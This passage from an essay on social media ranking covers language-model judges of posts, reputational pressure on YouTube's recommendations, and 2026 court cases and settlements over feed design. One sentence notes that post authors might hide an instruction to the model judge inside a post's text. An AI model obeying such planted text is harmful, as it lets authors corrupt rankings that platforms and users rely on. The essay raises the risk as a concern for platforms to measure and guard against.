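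This comparison favours a judge that gives middling answers. Suppose five people rate how much respect a joke shows, and three say 0 while two say 5. The average is 2, so a model that answers 2 has no error, although nobody gave that answer. The human raters, each compared with the average of the other four, are off by 3 points on average. The model looks far better than any of them because its answer falls between the two groups and represents neither. A platform might reasonably use the average as a single score for everyone, but it would be a poor guide to how much respect a particular user will see in the joke. The paper on the 19-value system suggests building separate classifiers for different groups of users.

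An average also depends on whose ratings go into it. Earlier research found that popular language models tend to reflect values common in Western countries. The researchers say their own ratings may have this bias, but that it is hard to detect because no objectively correct ratings exist for comparison. They tested the system only on people in the United States.

Rankings can depend on the model as well as the standard it is given. With identical instructions to fit the viewer's history, Qwen3.8 moved conspiratorial and extremist videos up the ranking and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Ghasemian and colleagues could not determine why, but they suspect restrictions built into Sol. When they explicitly asked the models to favour the viewer's political side, Sol declined 590 of 600 requests. Many people would approve of those refusals, but they reflect limits built into the model, which neither the platform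 nor the user chose. A platform that switches models may therefore change its ranking even if its standard stays the same.

Changing the prompt's wording can matter just as much. In the YouTube study, adding a few sentences of instructions reversed how two models treated conspiratorial videos. This sensitivity is useful when the change is deliberate, but it would be a defect if two prompts that mean the same thing to a person produced different feeds. Even the same prompt can give different results when the model's settings allow some randomness in its answers, as they did when Jia and colleagues ran GPT-4. A platform could measure both problems by rating the same posts several times with paraphrased prompts and counting how often their order changes.

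### Authors, cost and delay

The posts and videos in these studies came from people who had no reason to tailor them to a model judge. Once a judge affects how many people see a post, authors will adapt, as publishers did when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. Adapting to the criteria for partisan animosity could be easy, since an author can drop the insults and exclamation marks and still say calmly that supporters of the other party don't deserve to vote. An author with access to the same model could test drafts until one scored well. Some might hide an instruction to the model in the post, because the prompt includes the post's text.

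Some of this adaptation would be welcome, because calmer arguments are often better. But the scores could improve while the posts remain just as hostile. To detect this, a platform would have to keep comparing the model's ratings with new human ratings, particularly for posts that have just become popular.

The cost of running the model depends mainly on whether it judges posts or whole feeds. A rating of how much caring a post expresses is the same for every viewer, so a platform can store it and apply each user's weights with simple arithmetic. If the model ranks posts based on someone's viewing history, it has to produce a new ranking for each person at each visit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users write 5 million posts a day and 10 million people each open their feeds 20 times a day. Rating every post once takes 5 million requests to the model, while ranking every feed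 takes 200 million. The ranking requests are also much longer; with ten past videos and 30 candidates, the summaries in the YouTube study could come to 6,000 words per request.

Delay is a smaller problem if posts are rated before the user arrives. *Alexandria* takes five to ten seconds to collect and reorder about 70 posts, which is slow for a feed, but it spends much of that time waiting for X to supply them. A platform wouldn't have that wait. It would still need to rate breaking news quickly, because a false post can reach many people within minutes.

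### Who writes the standard

In each of these systems, researchers decided what the model should detect. Jia and colleagues used an established concept rather than inventing one, but they still wrote the criteria for rating posts with it. Someone else might have counted an insult to a whole party as worse than an insult to one politician. Sliders give users more control, but only over the weights. A religious user who turns up "tradition" gets the model's interpretation of tradition, which is based on a one-line definition and the examples in the prompt.

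Users could also write the standards. *Alexandria* proposes a "marketplace of values", in which communities define their own values and other people can adopt them. This would help with missing values such as queerness, which the people concerned could probably describe better than an academic list does. It would also let a group define loyalty to its leader as a value and share the setting with thousands of followers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far anyone's choices can move a feed from what most people see, so that users don't shut out opposing values entirely. The paper also recognises that a platform or a government could use the same method to force values on people, simply by setting the weights itself.

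Publishing the prompt would offer some protection. Outsiders can't see how human raters interpret a manual, but anyone with access to the same model can run a published prompt on a thousand posts and see which ones get low scores. They could check, for instance, whether equally harsh posts from two parties get the same score. The company would have to name the exact model and keep it available, because a test on a later version might give different results.

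## Reputation as a pressure on what platforms recommend

A platform may lose advertisers, users or political goodwill when people blame it for what it shows. For example, outsiders who test its ranking and find a fault can report it to a newspaper. Companies try to prevent this reputational damage, so other people's disapproval can affect a feed even if its users are happy with it. Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores and the media among the reasons platforms care about quality scores. Employees and users can also cause such damage.

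| Who | What they can do | What they mostly react to |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | Stop buying advertisements | Their own advertisements appearing beside offensive items |
| The press | Publish investigations that prompt others to act | Examples that reporters can find and show |
| App stores | Refuse to distribute the app | Breaches of the store's rules |
| Regulators and legislators | Question executives, impose fines, write new rules | Harm to the public, especially to children |
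| Employees | Object, resign or leak documents | Internal findings that managers ignored |
| Users | Use the service less, or leave | Their own experience of the feed |

### Why recommending brings more blame than hosting

A site that accepts uploads from anyone can truthfully say that it didn't choose a particular video. It can't say this about a recommendation, because its own system picked that video over millions of others and showed it to someone who hadn't asked for it. The recommendation also affects how many people see the video. A lecture claiming that NASA faked the moon landing does little harm with 60 views, but it may do more with 6 million. Critics can also ask a platform to stop recommending something without asking for censorship, so the platform has a weaker excuse for refusing.

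Platforms' rules reflect this difference. According to Arcamona and colleagues, Instagram makes some sensationalist or misleading posts ineligible for recommendation, however much engagement they attract. Legislators have begun to target feeds too. *Google sues to block California's under-16 feed ban on YouTube* (Rijo, 2026) describes a California law with fines of up to $50,000 per affected minor from January 2027. Google argues that picking the next video is a form of publishing. This argument may help Google in court, but it makes it harder for the company to tell critics that nobody there chose the video.

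### YouTube from 2017 to 2019

In February 2017, The Times of London reported that companies' advertisements were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. These included videos by David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader (Tubefilter, 2017). By 20 March, the British government, Marks & Spencer, HSBC, Audi and L'Oréal had withdrawn their British advertising, and Google had apologised. Britain was Google's largest market outside the United States and had brought in $7.8 billion in 2016, according to Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017). AT&T, Pepsi and Starbucks followed three days later. In total, more than 250 advertisers withdrew, according to MarTech's *Timeline*.

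These advertisers were complaining about where their advertisements appeared, not about recommendations, and Google first responded by giving them more control over placement. In August, YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online* announced limits on videos that users had flagged and that contained "controversial religious or supremacist content" but didn't break the rules. These videos would stay up behind a warning, but YouTube would not recommend them, run advertisements on them or allow comments. *YouTube Begins Quarantine of Hate Videos* (Morris, 2017) reports that the limits took effect on 24 August, soon after the violence at Charlottesville, but that YouTube had been preparing them for months under pressure from advertisers and governments. YouTube later said that its 2017 limits had cut views of supremacist videos by 80% on average. Because YouTube also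 restricted comments and sharing, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of no longer recommending the videos.

The wider change came in 2019, and this time the complaint was about recommendations. On 24 January, BuzzFeed News described how YouTube's "Up Next" suggestions led viewers towards conspiracy theories. Kelleher (2019), in *Up Next*, notes that YouTube announced its response the next day. It would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events like 9/11. The videos would still appear in search and could still be recommended to a channel's subscribers. YouTube could hardly have designed this in a day, so BuzzFeed's article probably affected the timing of the announcement more than its content.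 Other newspapers and magazines had been criticising the recommendations for at least a year.

YouTube uses outside raters, and classifiers trained on their ratings, to find borderline videos. Each rated video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on medical claims. In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that American watch time from recommendations of these videos had fallen by over 50%. By December, YouTube had made more than 30 changes, and *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70% fall, counting only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to.

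*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020), an independent study, also found a reduction, but a less lasting one. The researchers collected more than 8 million recommendations between October 2018 and February 2020, starting from the latest videos of over 1,000 news and information channels, and used a classifier to estimate how many were conspiratorial. The share fell from a peak of almost 10% in late 2018 to 3% in June 2019. But when the researchers gave more weight to recommendations shown beside popular videos, the share rose again after May 2019 and ended only 40% below its level at the January announcement. YouTube's result and theirs can both be accurate, because YouTube measured watch time and the researchers counted recommendations to viewers with no watch history. The researchers suggest that video creators may have learned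 to evade the system, or that YouTube may have automated a manual process or relaxed its criteria.

The change also affected what people shared on other sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) reports that people shared the demoted conspiracy videos less on Twitter and Reddit afterwards, but shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels on Reddit.

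### AI-generated video in 2026

Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened a new YouTube account and looked at the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's short videos) it received. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI Slop Problem And How Marketers Can Compete* reports that 104 of them were "AI slop", meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI video. In January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting AI slop a top priority for the year, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). eWeek's *YouTube CEO Says Cutting ‘AI Slop’ Is a 2026 Priority* reports that he promised to "reduce the spread of low quality AI content" by building on YouTube's systems against spam and clickbait.

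Much of what followed concerned removal and payment. Geo News' *In fresh crackdown on 'AI brainrot' content* reports that at least 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels on Kapwing's list had lost their accounts or all their videos. The New York Times then reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended to children. According to the Ukrainian site bzh.life's *YouTube рекомендує дітям ШІ-відео, замасковані під навчальний контент*, YouTube stopped paying five channels and removed several videos from YouTube Kids after the newspaper's reporters contacted it, but similar videos stayed up. Webtekno's *YouTube, Yapay Zekâ ile Üretilen Birçok Video Türünün Para Kazanmasını Durduruyor* lists three kinds of AI video that a YouTube executive said in August could no longer earn money: repetitive templates, disturbing clickbait such as animals in danger, and invented experts giving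 advice on subjects like health or finance.

In April, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and more than 200 other organisations and experts urged YouTube to stop recommending AI-generated videos to anyone under 18. In WTOP News' *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026), YouTube's spokesman cited labels, parental blocking and existing limits on YouTube Kids, but did not address that request. In November, *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) still advised viewers to cut their own time on Shorts.

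Ranking may still have changed. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube was testing a survey in which viewers rate AI slop on a five-point scale, and that creators who don't show their faces believe the algorithm now favours presenters on camera. But these reports don't give figures for how often YouTube recommended slop before and after the purge. Anyone could check for a change by repeating Kapwing's test. With 500 Shorts, the margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points either way (if each Short is an independent draw), so a fall from 21% to 10% would be obvious. The test would need several accounts, because a single new account is weak evidence about other people's feeds.

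### How much of the missing judgement reputation supplies

The worker paid by the box walks around the vase to avoid being blamed for breaking it. The nearest thing a platform has to that blame is damage to its reputation, and the threat of it can override what users want. In a post explaining its recommendations, YouTube says that viewers may report being very satisfied with flat-earth videos, but that it still doesn't want to recommend them. Such a video could do well on clicks, watch time and surveys, and YouTube would demote it anyway. The company calls this responsibility, and some of its staff surely mean it, but the post also mentions distrust among advertisers, the press and policy makers.

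Platforms have often acted after the damage was done, unlike the worker, who thinks about blame before she reaches the vase. In Faddoul and colleagues' data, conspiratorial recommendations peaked shortly before YouTube announced that it would reduce them. By the time Mohan made reducing AI slop a priority, 278 channels that published nothing else together had 63 billion views.

Outsiders also tend to complain about a type of video, since they can't review every recommendation. The company then has to turn the complaint into a definition that a classifier can apply, or act against whole channels. Faddoul and colleagues found that ten channels accounted for over 20% of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 but less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of these rising channels mixed conspiratorial videos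 with legitimate ones, and a judgement about a whole channel can't separate the two.

Publicity seems to influence which subjects get YouTube's attention. The researchers found few recommendations for videos about the three subjects YouTube had named in its announcement, and none for videos about coronavirus conspiracy theories. But YouTube still recommended videos about QAnon, a political conspiracy theory that the FBI had warned could motivate violence.

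Concern for reputation usually enters the ranking system as a company goal or a demotion rule. YouTube aims to keep views from recommendations of borderline videos below 0.5% of all views. On a platform with a billion views a day (an invented figure), that would allow just under 5 million. Four million views of either moon-landing hoaxes or false cancer cures would meet the goal, though the cures are far more dangerous. A demotion rule changes the scores of individual items. If the platform classified the angry political clip as borderline and halved its score from 0.85 to 0.425, the clip would rank below the explainer, which scores 0.48. But the rule can't help the platform choose between the explainer and another acceptable post, the kind of choice it makes most often.

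### Hidden harm and visible controversy

A company that cared only about its reputation would estimate the cost of a recommendation as

expected cost = chance that outsiders notice × loss if they do

Suppose a false cancer cure appears on 10 million homepages, with a 20% chance of a scandal that would cost $5 million. The expected cost is $1 million. Now suppose the platform recommends extreme diet videos to 2,000 people with eating disorders, and the chance of the same scandal is 0.1%. The expected cost is $5,000, even if the diet videos do more harm. (All of these figures are invented.)

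Outsiders are unlikely to discover harmful recommendations because they can't see other people's personalised feeds. Researchers therefore run audits with test accounts, as *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) explains. A test account can imitate someone's viewing history, but it can't show whom the real recommendations harmed.

Volunteers can reveal more. For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, people in 91 countries flagged 3,362 videos they regretted watching, and 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. This percentage alone doesn't show that recommended videos were worse than others, since recommendations accounted for about 70% of viewing, according to a 2018 article that Faddoul and colleagues cite. This method would also miss harm to a viewer who watches diet videos to the end and regrets nothing. Unless an employee leaks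 evidence of that harm, it may never damage the company's reputation.

The opposite error is failing to recommend valuable videos because they cause trouble. A resident's film of an air strike may be graphic and politically contentious, and also the best evidence of a war crime. Viewers and advertisers may complain if YouTube recommends it, but if YouTube doesn't, most people will never know that they missed it. VICE News cites a New York Times report that the detection tools YouTube introduced in August 2017 "inadvertently" removed thousands of videos documenting atrocities in the Middle East. People could at least see that those videos were gone, but if YouTube had only demoted them, their makers would have had trouble proving it, as the faceless creators do now.

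Classification errors make this worse. In Faddoul and colleagues' tests, 22% of the videos their classifier flagged were not conspiratorial, and some of these debunked conspiracy theories. A company that feared only bad press would have little reason to correct such errors, unless the videos' creators could draw public attention to them. Fear of blame can also protect harmful posts, as when Facebook's policy team reportedly limited the "hate bait" classifier because of its effect on right-wing publishers.

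### Whether advertisers and users leave

Platform staff reply that a company's long-term interests already push it towards good recommendations. Arcamona and colleagues argue that a company must protect its platform's health if it wants the platform to last. YouTube claims more specifically in its post that "Responsibility is good for business". Many advertisers opt out of borderline videos, so YouTube counts each view of one as a lost chance to earn money. That is true only if the viewer would otherwise have watched something with advertisements. YouTube may gain if she would otherwise have closed the app, or if the borderline video leads her to watch three more videos with advertisements.

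Advertisers left YouTube in 2017, though some left only in part. General Motors kept advertising on YouTube's home page, and Walmart and Johnson & Johnson kept buying space on a selection of channels called YouTube Preferred. The advertisers wanted brand safety, the industry's term for keeping advertisements away from content that would embarrass the advertiser. A platform can often provide this by removing the advertisement without changing what it recommends.

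Advertisers also don't reliably avoid poor content that isn't offensive. In VietNamNet's *Chuyên gia kêu gọi YouTube cấm triệt để video rác AI*, which retells a Bloomberg report, YouTube's spokesman says that mass-producing low-quality videos is not a viable business on the platform because its systems penalise the practice. But Kapwing estimated that the 278 slop channels earned $117 million a year from advertising. The estimate is rough and comes from a company with a product to sell, and the advertisers may not have known where their money went, but it suggests that they were not exerting much pressure.

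There is better evidence that users leave, at least over content that annoys them. In the Facebook and YouTube experiments described earlier, people eventually used the services more when ranking held back clickbait or tabloid videos. These users were reacting to their own feeds, not to a scandal. YouTube's surveys suggest that borderline videos satisfy only a very small portion of viewers, so demoting them should please nearly everyone else. But a viewer in that small group has no reason to leave over a video she enjoys, even if it spreads a lie about her neighbours. Her neighbours may have good reason to complain, but they would first have to learn what YouTube had recommended to her.

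## Legal liability for recommendations

Someone hurt by a recommendation can sue even if no journalist has noticed the harm, obtain the company's internal documents and ask a jury for damages. A company that expected to pay for such injuries would have a reason to predict them. But American courts disagree about what a recommendation is, and therefore about whether a platform can be liable for one at all.

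### Three ways to describe a recommendation

Suppose a video app shows a ten-year-old girl a clip of people choking themselves until they faint, and she dies copying it. A stranger made the clip, but the app's ranking system chose it for her. A court could treat the recommendation as the stranger's speech, which the platform only carried, or as the platform's own speech, a message that this video is for her. It could also treat the recommendation as a product feature that can be defective, like the catch on a washing machine door.

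| Description | Section 230 | First Amendment | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's speech | Usually blocks the claim | Protects the person who posted; the platform's own right is less clear | Rarely matters, because Section 230 ends the case first |
| The platform's own speech | Gives no protection | Gives strong but not unlimited protection | Fits badly, since courts seldom treat ideas as products |
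| A product feature | Gives no protection if the claim doesn't depend on the content | Gives weaker protection, or none | Applies if a defect caused the injury |

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress was responding to a New York case from the year before, in which a judge held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it screened its message boards. The ruling made it safer for a service to screen nothing. Congress wanted to remove that disincentive, so another part of Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

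The First Amendment limits how governments can restrict or penalize speech, including through court-awarded damages. It would protect a platform's own speech in most cases, though it doesn't fully protect fraud or defamation.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning. Courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who nearly died after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because the information in a book was not a product. An ordinary negligence claim requires a failure to take reasonable care but doesn't require a product, which is one reason plaintiffs often bring both claims.

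### How courts have answered

Most courts used to treat recommending other people's material as publishing it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested posts by Hamas to users, because arranging such material is what publishers do.

In 2023 the Supreme Court considered whether Section 230 protects platforms from liability for their recommendations, but left the question open. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Facebook and Google of aiding the terrorists. The Court unanimously rejected the Taamneh family's claim. It said the companies' algorithms appeared "agnostic" about content, matching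 any material with any user likely to view it, and that this did not amount to knowingly and substantially helping with an attack. The Gonzalez family's claim had much the same weakness, so the Court sent that case back without interpreting Section 230.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned challenges to Texas and Florida laws restricting how platforms moderate posts to the lower courts for further analysis. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own content standards. It expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave.

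The girl in the example above is based on Nylah Anderson, whose mother sued TikTok after it recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, relied on *Moody* to let part of the case go ahead. The court reasoned that Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech, so it doesn't cover a feed that is the platform's own expression. The court suggested that it might have ruled differently if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

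Other appeals courts have not followed. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* describes *M.P. v. Meta*, in which the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised a mass shooter. The judges conceded that Facebook directs racist content to receptive users for profit, but called any change to the law "a question for Congress, not for judges". Until the Supreme Court decides the issue, a plaintiff's chances may depend on where they can sue.

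Two rulings in the same week of August 2026 weakened platforms' legal position. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that a New Mexico court found that Section 230 does not protect a platform's product design, algorithms and engagement features. A day earlier, Judge Edward Davila in California refused to block a state law on feeds for minors. Meta, TikTok and Google had argued that the law interfered with their expression. Davila disagreed. He compared their feeds to "a mirror" of users' perceived interests and distinguished them from the moral judgements in the companies' written rules.

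TikTok has lost on two theories that are hard to reconcile. In the Pennsylvania case, the court treated TikTok's recommendations as its own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect it. The court in the California case did not treat them as TikTok's own speech, so the First Amendment didn't protect it either, at least at this early stage. The two laws apply somewhat different tests, and a late-night notification might plausibly be neither someone else's information nor an expression of the company's views. That seems less plausible for a decision to rank one video above another.

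These cases also affect what a company gains by adding normative signals to its ranking. Under Davila's reasoning, a feed that applies the company's own standards of quality would look more like expression, and get more protection, than one that ranks only by clicks. In the Third Circuit, the more a feed expresses the company's judgement, the weaker the company's claim to Section 230 immunity. In *Taamneh*, the companies benefited from having algorithms that treated all kinds of content alike. No court has yet compared an engagement feed with one that uses surveys or quality scores, so a legal department could argue for or against such signals.

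### The verdicts of 2026

The trials of 2026 mostly fit the third description. The plaintiffs sued over how the platforms worked rather than over the content of particular posts.

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley said that using social media as a child had caused her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (The Free Press Journal, 2026). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that on 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and assigned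 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Punitive damages, split in the same proportions, brought the total to $6 million. Meta's share was $4.2 million, about 0.002% of its 2025 revenue.

Kaley's lawyers blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). The Free Press Journal adds recommendation algorithms and constant notifications to the list. The jury's findings concern the design of each platform as a whole, so they don't show whether better recommendations would have spared her, or whether the same recommendations would have been harmless without autoplay.

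In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and Google appealed in July. An appeals court could still decide that Section 230 should have kept the jury from considering some of the features.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a different kind of case. The state's attorney general alleged that features of Meta's platforms helped predators exploit children, and the jury found violations of consumer protection law. The verdict gives little guidance about which posts a feed should favour. In August, according to Insights' *Meta Faces Sweeping Changes to Instagram and Facebook*, a judge in the state ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the platforms' effects on children's mental health, bringing the total to $942 million.

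An even larger New Mexico judgment has less to do with ranking. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that a judge set the penalty in October, after a jury found 43 million violations. The violations were false or misleading statements, mainly about privacy but also about Facebook's efforts against misinformation and hate speech. A company can avoid this kind of liability without changing what it recommends, by describing its feed accurately or saying less about it.

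### The settlement with the states

In the largest case, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August, and eight days later, before a verdict, the company settled with the attorneys general of nearly all the states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge has approved the deal. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement, according to AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

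Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which a parent can extend
- no access to most of either platform between midnight and 6 am by default
- silenced notifications at night and during school hours
- pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use
- hidden like counts by default

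Under its child safety settlement, Meta can keep its personalised recommendations. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and parents who use Meta's supervision tools can make it the default. Meta must also strengthen its restrictions on content about eating disorders, suicide and self-harm, the part of the agreement closest to a judgement about individual posts. Independent auditors will check the changes, according to *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* in The Indian Express.

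Default settings probably matter more here than optional ones. The Indian Express cites an internal document from the *K.G.M.* trial showing that 1.1% of teenage users had used Meta's existing daily limit. This suggests that few teenagers will choose the chronological feed, and the earlier experiments give mixed evidence about whether it would serve them better. Most of the terms concern time, probably because Meta can show an auditor that the app closed at midnight much more easily than it can show that the videos before midnight were good.

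In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) reports another complaint, that the states won concessions which would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or a court imposed them. A company can agree to such terms voluntarily, but the prospect of enormous penalties makes its agreement less voluntary than usual. Anadolu says the four states had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion.

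On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, dismissed early appeals by Meta and TikTok in the consolidated federal litigation, where 3,137 cases were pending. *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits* (Hamit, 2026) quotes the court as saying that Section 230 is "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". Meta can raise the defence again after a final judgment. The trial judge had already considered the platforms' features individually, holding that Section 230 barred some allegations about features tied to publishing other people's content and allowing other claims to proceed.

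### Harm to people who never saw the recommendation

Most plaintiffs in these cases are users or public bodies acting for them, but in New York, survivors and relatives of victims of the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting sued over what platforms had shown the killer. They said the platforms were addictive by design and had helped radicalise him. In 2025 an intermediate appeals court voted three to two to dismiss the claims under both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

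New York's highest court upheld the dismissal on 23 November 2026, by four votes to three, but for other reasons. It found that the complaints against 4chan, Discord and Amazon's Twitch never identified the addictive features. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the majority relied on causation for Meta, YouTube and Reddit. The majority reasoned that the shooter's decision to kill was so extraordinary that it broke the causal chain between the platforms' design and the deaths. The court did not decide whether Section 230 protected those three companies.

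Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the fourth vote, agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products", so a majority of the judges accepted that part of the theory. She thought a young user whose own mental health had suffered could probably show a sufficient connection. But she worried that if a correlation between using social media and a kind of crime were enough, liability would "sweep broadly, to say the least". She also noted that the complaints depended partly on the racist content the platforms made available.

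John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, objected to this distinction in WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026). He said its logical conclusion is that the shooter could sue over his addiction, but the families of the people he killed could not sue. Halligan would presumably answer that the law often treats a direct injury differently from one that results from another person's crime. Still, if other courts follow New York, liability will reflect harm to viewers much better than harm to third parties. It will rarely reflect diffuse harm, such as a slightly more hostile electorate, because no single person can prove that she suffered it.

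### Duties before anyone sues

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives platforms duties of their own, which avoids the argument over whose speech a recommendation is. The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to minors, public health, elections and mental well-being, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and submit to independent audits. They must also explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and offer at least one version that doesn't profile the user. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue.

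The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has acted against addictive design at least twice. In August 2024 it bound TikTok to its promise to withdraw a scheme in its Lite app that gave users points for watching videos. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main design broke the Act, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. In the Commission's view, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and might have to add effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommendations. A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to reply and is not a decision that it broke the law.

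The Commission doesn't need to prove that a particular video injured a particular child, so the Act can cover diffuse harm that lawsuits miss. But the company writes the first assessment of its own risks, and what counts as a "reasonable" step is open to dispute. In the TikTok finding, as in Los Angeles, the recommender system is one of the features that together make the app compulsive. A platform could respond by getting people to stop sooner without much changing which videos it recommends.

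American states have concentrated on feeds for minors. KGI counts more than 75 bills about social media algorithms in 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and companies or their trade groups challenged many of those in court. California's SB 976, the law Judge Davila declined to block, prohibits "addictive feeds" for children without verifiable parental consent and limits access to one hour a day by default, according to Masnick (2026) in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*. New York passed a similar law in 2024. Google's suit over California's separate ban on feeds for under-16s, described earlier, raises many of the same questions.

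Masnick mainly objects that SB 976 counts almost any personalised recommendation as addictive. If he is right about the definition, a feed that a platform built entirely from a teenager's own survey answers would face the same restrictions as one that maximised her viewing time. The law would then give the company no reason to develop the better feed. He also argues that companies can't know who is a child without checking everyone's age, which reduces adults' privacy.

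KGI's working group criticises blanket limits on personalisation for a related reason, and says chronological feeds also reward people who post spam. It proposes that platforms optimise minors' feeds by default for "long-term value" to those minors. A platform that didn't know enough about what has long-term value for them would have to give them a non-personalised feed. A company that wanted to keep personalised recommendations would therefore need to collect evidence that they were good for young users.

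The phrase "long-term value" is the weak point, because a company could define it as whether people still use the app next year. To address this, KGI would require platforms to publish the data and weights in their ranking systems, the metrics they use for long-term value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that design the feeds. Outsiders would then see if a company claimed to value well-being but rewarded its engineers for daily users. Some disclosure duties may themselves be unconstitutional in the United States. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. Numerical weights seem less controversial than a company's opinion of what counts as hate speech, but a company could make a similar argument against publishing them.

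### What a recommendation might cost in court

A firm that took liability seriously could estimate the legal cost of showing one item to one viewer as

expected cost = added chance of harm × chance of a successful claim × award

The added chance is the difference between showing the item and showing whatever would have taken its place. Suppose an extreme diet video adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious illness each time a certain viewer with an eating disorder sees it. One in 50 people who fall ill this way sues and wins, and the award is $6 million, as in *K.G.M.* The expected cost is $1.20 per showing. For a viewer without the disorder, let the added chance be 1 in 100 million, which makes the cost about a tenth of a cent. If a showing earns the platform one cent, it would lose money on the first viewer and make money on the second. (Apart from the award, these figures are invented.)

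An estimate like this would supply some of the information that click logs lack, and a platform could in principle use it in ranking alongside its other predictions.

The estimate would be far too low even if every input were right. If the illness does $3 million of damage, the expected damage in the example is $30 per showing, 25 times what the platform expects to pay. When injurers usually escape liability, economists who study tort law typically recommend multiplying the damages paid by those who don't. With one successful claim in 50, the jury would have to award $150 million. The Los Angeles jury's punitive damages only doubled the compensation. Juries may also err in the other direction by blaming a platform for an illness it didn't cause, and Meta insists that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health.

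The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the inputs for individual items, and verdicts on design don't provide them. Suppose Kaley had seen 200 items a day for ten years, 730,000 in all. Dividing $6 million equally among them would assign about $8 to each, whether it showed a kitten or gave a diet tip. A company that took this figure at face value would try to show its young users fewer items, without trying to choose better ones. The settlement with the states also mainly reduces how much they see, through a two-hour limit and a nightly closure.

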